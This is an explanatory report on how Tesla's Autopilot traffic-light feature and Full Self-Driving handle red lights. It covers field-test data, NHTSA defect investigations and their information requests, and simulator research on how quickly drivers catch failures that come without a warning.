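The Drive's *Newest Tesla Autopilot Update Makes the Car Stop at Green Lights* describes a video one Tesla owner made when the feature was new, in which the car missed some traffic controls, including lights, and detected others that weren't there. The video doesn't give a failure rate, and Tesla has updated its software many times since 2020.

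### Wrong confirmations

The driver can also confirm by mistake when it isn't safe to proceed. A driver might look at the green light for the next lane, or press the accelerator out of habit after dozens of green lights. If the software has correctly detected a red light, it may still stop the car, because Tesla says the car isn't designed to proceed through a junction on red. But if the software has misread the light as green, pressing the accelerator removes the only protection.

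According to Tesla's manual, if the driver confirms before the car has stopped at a stop sign, the car ignores the confirmation and stops anyway. The manual has no equally explicit rule for a driver who presses the accelerator at a red light.

Tesla tells drivers that they can confirm as soon as the red line appears, which minimises how much the car slows. After that, the car drives on by default. At 50 km/h, a driver who confirms 100 m before the line leaves about 7 seconds in which the light could turn yellow or red. Tesla says the car "may" stop if this happens, so the driver has to watch for the change. Confirming later leaves less time for the light to change but makes the car slow down more.

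### Needless braking at green

Tesla warns that stopping at a green light may confuse other drivers and could result in a collision, injury or death. It also warns that the car may slow down unexpectedly because it has detected a light or sign incorrectly.

The danger depends mostly on how closely the next vehicle is following. Suppose a Tesla travelling at 50 km/h brakes at 2 m/s² for a green light. The driver behind is going the same speed and takes 2.5 s to react because they don't expect anyone to brake there. If they are 1.5 s behind, or about 21 m, they can avoid a collision by braking at about 2.8 m/s², which is fairly gentle. If they are 0.5 s behind, the gap shrinks from 7 m to less than 1 m before they react, and they will almost certainly hit the Tesla.

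A needless stop is therefore usually less dangerous than running a red light, but it can happen far more often. The driver must confirm at every green light when there is no vehicle ahead, and a driver who is slow to do so creates a small risk for the people behind. The repeated slowing may also lead drivers to switch the feature off, and then the car no longer stops for red lights.

### Tesla's warnings and the driver's task

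Besides poor visibility and obstructed signals, Tesla warns about successive lights that are very close together, where it says the feature is particularly unlikely to work as intended. It says the feature works best on roads that Teslas use frequently. The feature may or may not stop at railway crossings, toll booths, crosswalks or temporary lights near roadworks. Tesla says its list of limitations is not exhaustive.

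The incomplete maps add more uncertainty, and drivers must connect the car to Wi-Fi to update them. The car may fail to stop at the end of a T-junction if there is no stop sign or stop line, or if the map doesn't include the junction. A driver can't tell from the road whether a particular light or junction is on the map.

The behaviour also differs between countries. According to the Canadian manual, the car slows down and stops at roundabouts, but the manuals for the UK and the Netherlands list roundabouts among the places where it may or may not stop.

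None of these warnings includes a probability. "May not stop" could mean that the car fails to stop on one approach in ten or one in a hundred thousand, and a driver would reasonably supervise the two cars differently. Without a figure, the driver can only safely assume that the car could miss any light.

As with FSD, Tesla tells drivers never to predict when or where the feature will stop or continue, yet a driver can notice that the red stop line is missing from the screen only by expecting it. Drivers can decide for themselves whether to stop, then check the screen to see whether the car will do the same. If the light is red and the screen shows no red line, the driver should brake immediately, without waiting to see whether the car slows down.

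The driver has to look further away from the road for this check in a Model 3 or Model Y than in a Model S. The Model S shows the line on the instrument cluster behind the steering wheel, where a short glance down is enough. The Model 3 and Model Y show it on the central touchscreen.

### What field tests in Wisconsin measured

Few researchers have studied the feature independently. Li and colleagues, a group mainly from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, tested it on public roads and released the data. They drove a Tesla Model Y through junctions in Madison, Middleton, Fitchburg and Verona, on roads with speed limits from 25 to 50 mph. GPS devices recorded the car's position ten times a second, and a camera on the windscreen filmed the drive. In some runs the Tesla followed a 2020 Subaru Outback. They ran all the tests at night to limit disruption to other traffic.

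They sorted the recordings by what the car was doing. Their detailed counts are:

| Behaviour | Recorded runs |
|---|---|
| Stopping for a red or yellow light | 13 |
| Stopping for a green light | 9 |
| Stopping for a stop sign | 12 |
| Accelerating at a green light after permission, before the car had stopped | 10 |
| Accelerating at a green light after permission, from a standstill | 9 |
| Accelerating from a stop sign after permission | 4 |
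| Following the Subaru away from junctions | 3 |
| Following the Subaru through green lights | 28 |

These add up to 88 runs. A second table groups the runs differently and adds up to 89, yet its bottom row gives a total of 74. The stated total distance is 41 km, but its parts add up to about 35 km. The discrepancies don't affect the description of how the car behaves, but anyone using the data should count the runs again.

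The tests broadly confirm the manual. The Tesla slowed for green lights when it had no vehicle to follow, and stopped at the line if the driver didn't press the accelerator. When it detected the Subaru ahead, it followed that car through the light without slowing or asking for confirmation.

#### The model of braking and acceleration

Li and colleagues also fitted a standard traffic model to the recordings. The model calculates the car's acceleration from its speed v, the speed of the vehicle ahead v_lead, and the distance s between them:

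acceleration = k × (V(s) − v) + λ × (v_lead − v)

V(s) is the model's ideal speed at distance s. It rises with distance and levels off at a maximum. The constant k sets how strongly the car corrects towards that speed, and λ sets how strongly it responds to the difference in speed between the two vehicles. To model a stop, Li and colleagues treated the stop line as a stationary vehicle.

The best fit for stopping was k = 0.75 and λ = 0.81. Both values were 0.09 for accelerating after permission. Li and colleagues conclude that the car begins to slow early and responds strongly when it stops, but accelerates gently.

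Early braking would help a supervising driver, but the fitted values can't be used to tell where the braking begins. For a car still far from the line at 40 mph, they give a deceleration of more than 11 m/s², which is more than an ordinary car can manage. The model may describe the middle of a stop reasonably well, but its predicted speeds during stops were typically off by about 1.7 m/s.

#### How close the vehicle ahead has to be

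In another experiment, the Subaru drove at a steady speed towards a green light, and the driver of the Tesla, which had a set speed of 40 mph, switched the feature on at different distances behind it. The Tesla followed the Subaru through the junction when it was about 40 m or 60 m behind, but slowed and stopped at the green light when it was about 90 m or 150 m behind.

Li and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 90 m, but their four trials support only a threshold somewhere between about 60 m and 90 m, or 3.4 to 5 s behind the Subaru at 40 mph. They acknowledge that they couldn't control the distances precisely. The threshold might also differ by day, at other speeds, or behind a vehicle of another size.

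The experiment helps explain why the feature can seem inconsistent. The car may drive through a green light on one approach but stop at the same green light on the next because the vehicle ahead is 20 or 30 m further away. A driver can't judge that distance reliably, but the colour of the stop line on the screen should show whether the car plans to stop.

#### Errors and notice times

The study doesn't report how often the feature missed a light, misread one or failed to stop, and the 13 runs at red and yellow lights are too few to establish that such failures are rare. Even if the car had stopped correctly on 13 independent approaches, a true failure rate of up to about 20% would be consistent with that result at the 95% confidence level. The runs also weren't fully independent, because the car repeatedly passed through the same three junctions.

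Li and colleagues don't report how long before braking the message or the red line appeared. Their GPS data includes the position of each stop line, so other researchers could use it to measure how far from the line the car began to slow. To measure how much notice the display gave, they would also need a recording of the car's screen synchronised with the GPS data, but the camera in these tests faced the road.

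## The US investigation of red-light running under Tesla's Full Self-Driving

FSD drives through green lights without asking the driver to confirm, so it lacks the main protection of Tesla's older junction feature. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating how often FSD breaks traffic laws and whether drivers get enough notice to prevent the violations.

The case number is PE25012. "PE" stands for preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a US defect investigation, in which NHTSA examines complaints, crash reports and other signs of a possible safety defect. If the evidence suggests the problem may be real and significant, NHTSA moves to a second stage called an engineering analysis, as the trucking news site Land Line explains in *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. NHTSA may seek a recall if it concludes the vehicles pose an unreasonable risk to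 safety.

### The reports behind the investigation

NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened the investigation, which covers every Tesla that has had FSD (Supervised) or FSD (Beta), an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. NHTSA had by then linked 58 incidents to the system, including 14 crashes. The incidents injured 23 people and killed nobody.

The 58 incidents came from 44 complaints that vehicle owners sent to NHTSA, 11 crash reports from Tesla, and three press reports. Tesla filed its reports under the federal Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving. The press reports NHTSA cites are a MotorTrend review of a 2023 Model Y, a Business Insider comparison of Tesla and Waymo, and a Forbes test drive.

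NHTSA describes three main types of behaviour:

| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports from Tesla | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop, stay stopped or show the right signal at a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane, or trying to enter a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Driving straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

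The rows overlap because some reports involve more than one type. In all six crash reports in the first row, a Tesla with FSD active approached a red light, continued into the junction and collided with other vehicles. Four of these crashes injured at least one person.

### What owners say happened

NHTSA groups three allegations in its 18 complaints about red lights: that the car didn't stay stopped for the whole red phase, that it didn't stop fully, and that it didn't correctly detect the signal and display it on the screen. NHTSA doesn't say how many complaints make each allegation, so some may be only about a wrong icon in a car that stopped correctly.

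*美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a reprint of a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua on the opening of the case, describes complaints from owners. They alleged that FSD had failed to identify traffic lights accurately or to stop fully at red, and that Tesla had neither solved nor acknowledged the problem.

Even an accurate complaint of this kind does not establish the cause. An owner can see the real light, the screen and the car's movement, but not the signal state the software detected or the response it planned. The owner could reasonably report that FSD "did not recognise" a red light even if the software had identified it correctly and planned the wrong response.

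Some owners also alleged that, as the car approached a red light, FSD gave no warning of what it would do. The screen may have shown nothing about the planned response, the driver may not have noticed what it showed, or the driver may have expected a chime and heard none. Each problem would need a different fix, and a short written complaint may not make clear which one occurred.

### Cars that stopped and then set off

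In at least some of the six red-light crashes, the car appears to have stopped completely and then driven into the junction. NHTSA doesn't say whether perception or planning was at fault.

Several explanations are possible. The software may have read the red light correctly at first, then mistaken another lane's green light for its own. It may have kept reading the light correctly while the planner moved the car anyway. Or it may never have detected the light and stopped for another reason, such as a vehicle ahead that then drove away. In the first case, the screen might show a green light before the car moved. In the second, it might show red throughout, and the driver would have no cue until the car started rolling. The driver may then have only two or three seconds to prevent a crash, based on the earlier calculation for a stopped car.

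More than one incident happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA consulted the Maryland Transportation Authority and the State Police, and its preliminary work indicated that the problem "may be repeatable". NHTSA doesn't identify the cause. Several of so few reports would be unlikely to come from one place if errors were equally likely at every junction, so something about this one probably made the error more likely, such as the position of the lamps, the order in which the lanes get green, or a mistake in Tesla's map.

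NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to address the problem at Joppa, but doesn't describe what Tesla did. If Tesla only corrected a map entry, FSD might still fail at other junctions with a similar layout. If Tesla changed how the software links lights to lanes, the change could help at many other junctions.

### When a responsible driver has no time to supervise

Since NHTSA holds the driver fully responsible for obeying traffic law, the matter might seem settled.

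NHTSA's investigation, however, focuses on whether some of FSD's driving actions "forestall the driver's supervision" when they are unexpected. A driver can be responsible for supervising the car and still have no practical opportunity to correct it. For example, NHTSA says that in some of the wrong-lane incidents, FSD appeared to change into an opposing lane with little notice or opportunity for the driver to intervene.

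Drivers who watch the light with a foot near the brake, as Tesla asks, may have time to stop the car on a long approach. But, as explained earlier, they may see no sign of an error until the car fails to brake.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time. In its information request of 3 December 2025, NHTSA tells Tesla to assess this for every reported crash, including crashes in which FSD may not have adequately indicated its intended response. Tesla must consider whether the driver could have prevented the violation and whether the driver could have prevented its consequences. The answers can differ, because a driver might brake too late to stop before the line but early enough to avoid the crossing traffic.

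NHTSA asks Tesla how FSD had classified the driver's attention before each crash and whether it had detected hands on the steering wheel. This matters because if the driver was looking at a phone, the crash is weak evidence that an attentive driver would also have failed to prevent it.

### Accurate, conspicuous and timely

By December, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports filed under the federal order and four media reports. These 80 items cover all the types of violation in the investigation, not only red-light running. NHTSA also extended its definition of the alleged defect to railway crossings.

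In its letter, NHTSA says it will consider, among other things, whether indications and warnings of FSD's intended responses are accurate, conspicuous and early enough for a driver to supervise safely and intervene.

An indication is *accurate* if it matches what the car is about to do, even if that is a mistake. At a red light, a message that the car will drive on is accurate if the planned path crosses the line, and a message that it will stop is not.

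To be *conspicuous*, the indication must be noticeable to a driver who is watching the road and the lights at a junction, as Tesla asks. That driver could miss a thin line on a central touchscreen even if it were accurate and appeared several seconds early.

NHTSA doesn't say how many seconds would make an indication *timely*. As the earlier calculations showed, no single figure would suit every approach.

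A warning helps only if it meets all three conditions. It doesn't help if it is early and loud but wrong, or if it is correct but sounds as the car crosses the line.

NHTSA defines the alleged defect as either a response that may break traffic law or a failure to give adequate notice of the intended response. Under this definition, running a red light counts even if FSD announced it clearly beforehand. Better displays might make such an error easier to correct, but Tesla could not resolve the whole case by adding them.

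### What FSD shows, and what NHTSA wants to know about it

FSD displays the state of traffic lights on the car's screen, and owners have complained that it showed the wrong one. It also has the "Take over immediately" alert described earlier and warnings for inattentive drivers. Neither the alert nor the warnings are designed for cases where the software classifies a red light as green with high confidence.

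NHTSA asks Tesla to explain how and when FSD indicates its planned driving responses, including what triggers each indication, how long it lasts and what makes it noticeable. It also asks about conflicts between what the system indicates and what it plans to do. For example, the screen might show a stop while the car is preparing to drive on.

A separate request covers what the driver sees or hears when FSD takes an action that may violate traffic law. Tesla must list every indication and alert, state how long after detection each one occurs, and supply an image of each visual alert as the driver would see it. If the software has misread a light, FSD may give no alert and show only what it ordinarily shows about its plan.

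Tesla must also explain any alerts that the system generates but doesn't show to the driver. If FSD had generated such an alert before running a red light, the software would have detected some sign of trouble without warning the driver.

For every incident, NHTSA wants the time between the first alert and the alleged violation, and the car's speed when the alert began, along with the same two figures for any takeover request. These figures show whether the alert could have helped. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h gives its first alert 2 s before the stop line. It is then about 28 m away and needs about 14 m to stop under hard braking of 7 m/s², which leaves the driver 1 s to respond. A driver who takes 1.5 s will cross the line.

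The letter includes Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control in the system under investigation, so Tesla also has to explain that feature's stop line and messages, and how it decides that a feature no longer needs a "beta" label.

### A timeline of the last 30 seconds

For each incident with a confirmed or alleged crash, NHTSA requires a timeline that starts 30 s before the first violation. It ends with the last violation, the driver switching the system off or the crash, whichever comes last. Tesla must give a time for each change in:

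- what the software perceived, whether it was right, and whether it conflicted with the map
- the signal state that the system indicated to the driver
- the planned response, and how the system indicated it
- alerts and warnings
- whether the car was stopped or moving
- the driver's steering, braking and accelerator inputs

This information is needed to tell a misread light from a bad plan or a misleading display. Suppose a Tesla is waiting at a light that stays red. The software's reading changes from red to green 3.0 s before a crash, the icon on the screen turns green 2.9 s before it, the car moves off 2.5 s before it, and the driver brakes 1.0 s before it. The cause would be a misread light. The screen would have given the driver 0.4 s of notice before the car moved, and the driver would have braked 1.5 s after it moved.

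If the software had kept reading the light as red but changed its planned response to driving on, planning would be at fault. No outside observer could distinguish these two cases by watching a video of the road.

At 50 km/h, a car travels over 400 m in 30 s, so the timeline should cover most approaches in full. But if the car had been waiting at the light for 45 s, the timeline would begin after it stopped and might not show how the software had read the light during the approach.

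The requirement also leaves out incidents without a crash, such as those in which a driver intervened successfully. Tesla must still hand over its data and any videos for these incidents, including recordings of the centre display, but NHTSA would have to reconstruct the sequence of events itself.

### Tesla's response and the deadlines of 2026

According to Xinhua, Tesla had not responded publicly when the investigation opened, though it updated its software that week. Xinhua doesn't report whether the update changed how FSD handles red lights.

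NHTSA originally required Tesla's answers by 19 January 2026, with possible fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to comply. It then moved the deadlines several times. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records the first extension, and later memos record the others:

| NHTSA's decision | Information concerned | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
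| 15 January | Everything except the list of vehicles | 23 February |
| 20 February | Vehicle data and video for the incidents | 9 March |
| 4 March | Tesla's tests and its software changes | 13 April |
| 20 March | Crash timelines and assessments | In stages until 17 April |

In January, Tesla cited the holidays and two other large NHTSA requests it was answering at the same time. It had also searched its records for words people might use to describe a traffic violation, and still had 8,313 results to check by hand, which would take roughly 28 working days at about 300 a day. Tesla said the search returned many unrelated items, so 8,313 isn't the number of violations.

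Tesla expected to prepare the detailed information on only about ten incidents a week. At that rate, NHTSA's 80 items alone would take about eight weeks if each were a separate incident.

In February, Tesla said it needed more time to convert the vehicle data and video into readable files and upload them, according to NHTSA. The material, which Electrek (2026) describes as critical crash data, includes files from each car's event data recorder and from the internal network that connects its components.

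The March extensions may also have affected what NHTSA would receive. NHTSA and Tesla agreed that the information on tests and software changes would cover only FSD (Supervised), although the original letter also included FSD (Beta) and the older junction feature. For the crash timelines, NHTSA set a separate date for detailed written accounts of incidents for which the agreed data was unavailable. Tesla can explain in a written account what it believes happened, but without recorded times the account can't show whether the driver had 0.5 s or 3 s to respond.

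Tesla doesn't appear to have published a substantive reply. Its known position, based on its manual and its Level 2 classification, is that the driver must pay full attention and decide whether to stop. NHTSA asked whether Tesla thinks an attentive driver could have prevented the reported crashes.

The public may never see the full answers. In an earlier FSD case, Tesla asked to keep an entire response confidential, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that no public version exists. Land Line counted 55 documents on that case's page and found that nearly all were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

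In October 2026, UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* mentioned PE25012 without reporting any change in its status. NHTSA appears not to have closed the case, upgraded it or sought a recall. It has therefore not concluded whether FSD has a defect in how it handles red lights.

### EA26002: warnings when the cameras can't see well

In a separate investigation, NHTSA has gone further and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and examines whether FSD detects when glare, fog or airborne dust impairs its cameras and alerts the driver in time to respond.

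The software may be able to tell from a washed-out image that the camera isn't working well and warn the driver, unlike when it misreads a red light with high confidence. Tesla began moving to a camera-only approach in mid-2021 and added a *degradation detection system* to recognise such conditions.

The case began in October 2024 with four crashes and covered nine by the time of the upgrade, including one fatal crash. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD didn't detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or didn't alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

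Tesla reported the fatal crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the system the next day. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

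NHTSA looks at how noticeable an alert is as well as when it appears. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, NHTSA asks why it made these changes and whether it studied their effect on drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene. Without a chime, a driver who is watching the road may not notice the alert, however early it appears.

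Tesla may have had a reason to make the alert less intrusive, since drivers might have learned to ignore it if it went off often when FSD was working well. NHTSA asks whether the software involved a similar trade-off, with changes that reduced false detections and needless braking in poor visibility also causing FSD to miss more real problems.

NHTSA is also concerned about what drivers believe before they start a journey. It lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. In one, a driver using FSD asked whether he could text while driving, and Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". In another, Musk claimed that FSD can operate in all conditions. A driver who believes such statements may look at the road less, and would then need a more conspicuous warning than the fully attentive driver Tesla's manual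 describes.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. A week earlier, Tesla asked for more time, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. These include the answers on individual crashes and on the alerts that drivers receive.

The conditions examined in EA26002 can also hide a traffic light from the cameras, although the investigation isn't about traffic lights. If FSD detected sun glare blinding its forward camera as it approached a junction, it could warn the driver even if it couldn't read the light. The late alerts in this case suggest that drivers can't yet rely on such a warning.

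### Why the reports give no failure rate

Dividing 58 incidents by 2,882,566 vehicles gives about one report per 50,000 vehicles. This ratio differs from FSD's failure rate, which would be the number of red lights it mishandled divided by the number it encountered. Neither number is public. The ratio also isn't the chance that a particular car will ever run a red light under FSD.

The first is uncertain partly because most errors may leave no record. A driver who brakes in time has little reason to write to NHTSA, and Tesla has no crash to report when a car runs a red light on an empty road. But some complaints may be mistaken, and two people can report the same incident.

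Publicity can also change the number of complaints, even if the cars perform the same. The count rose from 44 in NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) to 62 eight weeks later. FSD may have made more errors in those weeks, but owners may also have heard about the investigation and reported incidents they otherwise wouldn't have.

The crash reports are more systematic, because Tesla must report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was active within 30 s of the impact, even if the driver had switched it off before the crash. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* reports that Tesla redacts the crash narrative and the software version, so the public often can't tell whether the car was using FSD or the simpler Autopilot.

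Crash reports can arrive late or not at all. NHTSA says in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that Tesla submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. In the visibility case, Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying every relevant crash, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

The number of red lights encountered is just as uncertain. NHTSA's vehicle total includes every Tesla that has ever had FSD, whether the owner uses it daily or tried it once. US drivers can subscribe for $99 a month and cancel at any time, according to Digital Trends, so the number of active users can vary from month to month.

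An illustrative calculation shows how much these gaps matter. Suppose there were 25 valid reports of FSD mishandling a red light, and people reported between one in ten and one in a thousand errors. There would then have been between 250 and 25,000 errors. If FSD had encountered between 100 million and 10 billion red lights, its failure rate would be between one in 40 million and one in 4,000. A driver who encounters ten red lights a day would see an error about once in 11,000 years at the lower rate and about once a year at the higher one.

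Crash counts are also limited because they measure the car and its driver together. A low count could result from FSD making many errors and drivers correcting nearly all of them, or from FSD rarely making errors and drivers rarely noticing when it did. The count can't distinguish between these cases, even though drivers would be failing at their task only in the second.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for some of the missing data, including the miles driven each month with FSD active, the number of vehicles with FSD, and whether owners had bought it, subscribed or received a free trial. Miles would be a better basis for a failure rate than vehicles, but many of those miles may be on motorways without traffic lights. To calculate how often FSD fails at a red light, NHTSA would also need the number of red lights FSD approached and a record of each time the driver braked because the car was about to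 run one.

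## Experiments on failures that come without a warning

Crash reports don't show how often drivers correct FSD's errors. In a driving simulator, researchers cause the error, so they can record when it begins, whether the driver intervenes and how long that takes.

### Steering failures in a Leeds simulator

One of the most detailed experiments on silent failures involves steering rather than traffic lights. Mole and colleagues recruited 20 staff and students of the University of Leeds, aged 20 to 32, 17 of them with a UK driving licence. Each sat in a simulator that didn't move, with a steering wheel and a large projection screen. The simulated car drove at 8 m/s (18 mph) on a road 3 m wide, which ran straight for two seconds and then curved with a radius of 80 m. The automation was a recording of a practised driver, and the steering wheel turned by itself to match.

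Each trial lasted 15 s. Between 5 and 9 s after the start, the software added a constant error to the car's turning rate, and the car began to drift towards one edge of the road. There was no alert. Participants had to keep the car between the road edges and took control by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel.

Mole and colleagues graded each failure by F, the time the car would take to reach the edge if the driver did nothing. They repeated four failures, with F between 2.23 s and 9.55 s, six times each. In the most severe, the car stopped turning and went straight on. They mixed in 24 other failures, with F from 2.95 s to 19.51 s, so that participants couldn't learn to recognise a few patterns.

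In half of the 192 trials, participants also did a listening task. They pressed a button whenever they heard certain target letters and afterwards reported how many of each they had heard. The task took up some of their attention but left their eyes free to watch the road.

The car left the road in only nine trials (0.25%). Without the listening task, every takeover came before the car reached the edge. In about 14% of trials, the 15 s ran out before the participant took over, which could happen in mild failures because the car was still well inside the road.

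### How takeover time depends on the failure

Mole and colleagues fitted a model to the results of 19 participants, after excluding one who kept moving the wheel during automated driving. It predicts the average time left before the car reaches the edge at the moment the driver takes over:

time left = 0.33 + 0.36F − 0.10L − 0.01FL

L is 1 with the listening task and 0 without it. The takeover time is F minus the time left, so without the task it is about 0.64F − 0.33. For the four repeated failures, the model gives these averages:

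| Time to the edge if the driver does nothing (F) | Takeover time | Time left at takeover | Takeover time with the listening task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s | 1.2 s |
| 4.68 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s | 2.8 s |
| 7.12 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s | 4.4 s |
| 9.55 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s | 6.0 s |

When drivers had one more second to respond to a failure, they responded about 0.64 s later, which left them 0.36 s of extra margin. The listening task delayed their responses only slightly, but it made their first steering correction about 12% smaller for the same time left.

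There is a lot of variation around the averages, and it grows with F. About 61% of the variation in the model's predictions comes from the same person responding differently from one trial to the next, and about 35% from differences between people. Keeping drivers who respond slowly out of these cars would therefore remove only part of the risk.

The model can also estimate how often drivers outside the experiment would take over too late. Mole and colleagues counted a takeover as too late if less than 0.5 s remained. For a failure with F = 2 s, they predict that 1.3% of takeovers would be too late without the listening task and 4.4% with it.

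They regard such figures as a minimum because their participants had practised, met failure after failure, and had no traffic or screens to look at, although the lack of motion and engine noise may have slowed participants a little. Earlier research found that drivers take about a second longer to respond to takeover requests they don't expect. If drivers responded one second later, the model predicts that the car would leave its lane in more than 75% of failures in two realistic examples, a bend on a rural road (F = 1.6 s) and one on a motorway (F = 2.7 s).

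### Why drivers respond to how quickly danger grows

The results lie between two patterns. If drivers needed a fixed time to react, the takeover times in the table would all be the same. If they waited until the car was a fixed time from the edge, the times left would all be the same.

Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers may add up the error they see over time and act when the total is large enough. In a simple version, the visible error grows at a steady rate k and the driver acts when the total reaches a threshold A. After t seconds the total is ½kt², so the driver acts at t = √(2A/k), when the error itself has reached √(2Ak). If the error grows four times as fast, the driver responds in half the time, but the error is twice as large by then. This matches the direction of the Leeds results, though it isn't the model fitted to them.

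Similar models describe braking. Mole and colleagues cite research on adaptive cruise control that failed without warning to slow for a vehicle ahead. The visible error was *looming*, the growth of that vehicle in the driver's field of view. Drivers braked later than when driving manually, and a model could reproduce this delay by assuming they ignored the looming they expected the car to deal with.

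### Why a missed red light is harder to notice

In the steering experiment, the car left its proper path as soon as the failure began, and the driver could see how far from the road edge. When the car misses a red light, the driver sees no such sign until the car should start braking.

Even then, the visible error is small at first. In the earlier example, a car at 50 km/h usually brakes at 2 m/s². One second after it should have begun to brake, it is only 1 m further along than it should be. But the braking needed to stop at the line rises faster the longer the car fails to brake. It goes from 2.0 to 2.8 m/s² after one second, 4.7 m/s² after two, and about 7 m/s², the assumed limit of hard braking, after two and a half.

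If no vehicle is waiting at the line, the driver has no looming vehicle to notice, and the junction grows in view just as it would on a correct approach to a green light. A driver can see that a car is drifting off the road without thinking about traffic rules, but to recognise a lack of braking as an error, the driver must check that the light is red and applies to the car's lane.

The physical response differs too. Participants in Leeds had their hands on the wheel and the paddles within reach of their fingers, while a driver at a traffic light may have to lift a foot from the floor. The Leeds takeover times therefore can't simply be applied to a red light.

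*Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019) calls a failure predictable if external cues suggest that it may occur, and unpredictable otherwise. Low sun behind a traffic light is a cue that the car may miss the light, since a driver dazzled by the sun can guess that the camera is affected too. The driver gets no such cue when the car links its lane to the wrong signal in clear weather.

### A simulated car that ran red lights

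Rossi, Gastaldi and colleagues at the University of Padua (2021) tested this failure directly in *A comparative simulator study of reaction times to yellow traffic light*. They had 33 students, aged 21 to 29, supervise an automated car on a road with 21 signalised junctions and a 70 km/h limit. The car behaved correctly at 18 of the junctions, stopping at six red lights and three yellow ones and driving through six green lights and three yellow ones. At the other three, it approached a yellow light without slowing down and, unless the driver intervened, crossed after the light had turned red.

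Participants had been told they could intervene whenever they considered a situation critical. Five of the 33 (15%) never did. When asked why, all five said they trusted the car so much that they saw no need.

Of the other 28, only 14 braked at all three failures. Rossi and colleagues measured braking times from the moment the light turned yellow, and compared them with those of 24 other students who drove manually:

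| Situation | Braking times recorded | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 713 | 2.05 s | about 1.7 s |
| First failure | 15 | 3.55 s | 3.48 s |
| Second failure | 27 | 3.16 s | 3.07 s |
| Third failure | 27 | 2.68 s | 2.91 s |

At the first failure, fewer than half of the 33 drivers have a recorded braking time. The rest may have let the car run the light or reacted in some other way, such as by accelerating. The first failure is the most relevant to real roads, where a driver may have passed hundreds of lights without seeing an error. By the third failure, drivers had reason to expect one, and they braked almost 0.9 s sooner on average than at the first.

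Whether a braking time of 3.5 s is quick enough depends on how far the car was from the line when the light changed. In the manual experiment, that distance was 95 m. A car travelling at 70 km/h needs 27 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s², so the driver would have to brake within about 3.5 s. If the failures happened at a similar distance, about half of the drivers who braked at the first failure did so too late to stop before the line.

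Part of the delay may have been reasonable. A manual driver decides whether to stop as soon as the light turns yellow, but a supervising driver can wait to see what the car does. This car was right to drive through three of the yellow lights. If it normally braked at 3 m/s², it would not have started braking until about 1.6 s after the light turned yellow. The manual drivers also met 32 yellow lights in 40 approaches, so they were more prepared to brake.

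The experiment doesn't cover a light that has been red since it came into view. In that case the driver would have longer to prepare, but no change of colour would draw attention to it at the critical moment. The 15% is also uncertain because the drivers were few and young.

### Supervising a human who drives remotely

On real roads, some evidence comes from remotely driven vehicles supervised by a safety driver. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) analyses safety drivers' interventions. In 7.65% of them, a traffic light had turned red as the vehicle approached. The remote driver made the wrong decision in 71.4% of these red-light cases, by trying to cross or by braking too hard, and reacted late, slowly or not at all in the rest. Nearly two-thirds of the red-light cases happened above 19 mph.

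These percentages could come from as few as 14 interventions. They show that a supervisor can sometimes catch a bad decision at a changing light, but not how often supervisors miss one, because they include only the times the safety driver stepped in. A safety driver also has more reason to expect errors than the owner of a car that usually stops correctly.

### Other silent failures at Level 2

Researchers have also tested how drivers supervise Level 2 cars when obstacles appear. In Wang, Yan and colleagues' *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), 48 drivers each supervised a simulated car through a city. The car failed without warning six times per driver, for example when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. In another case, a pedestrian crossed at a junction against a red light, but the car itself never ran a red light.

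The drivers failed to take over in 32 of the 218 events in the results, or about 15%. They took over about 1.1 s later for hidden hazards than for visible ones, and about 0.6 s later at night than by day. Three-quarters of the drivers saw extra information about what the car had detected or planned, so the 15% doesn't apply to an ordinary car without such displays. They had also practised one silent failure beforehand.

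Experiments in this area often repeat the failure because one failure per person yields little data, but the repetition gives participants practice, which is a common problem. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), another Level 2 experiment, every automated trial includes a silent failure that puts the car on course to hit a motorcycle. After the first trial or two, participants may well be looking for it.

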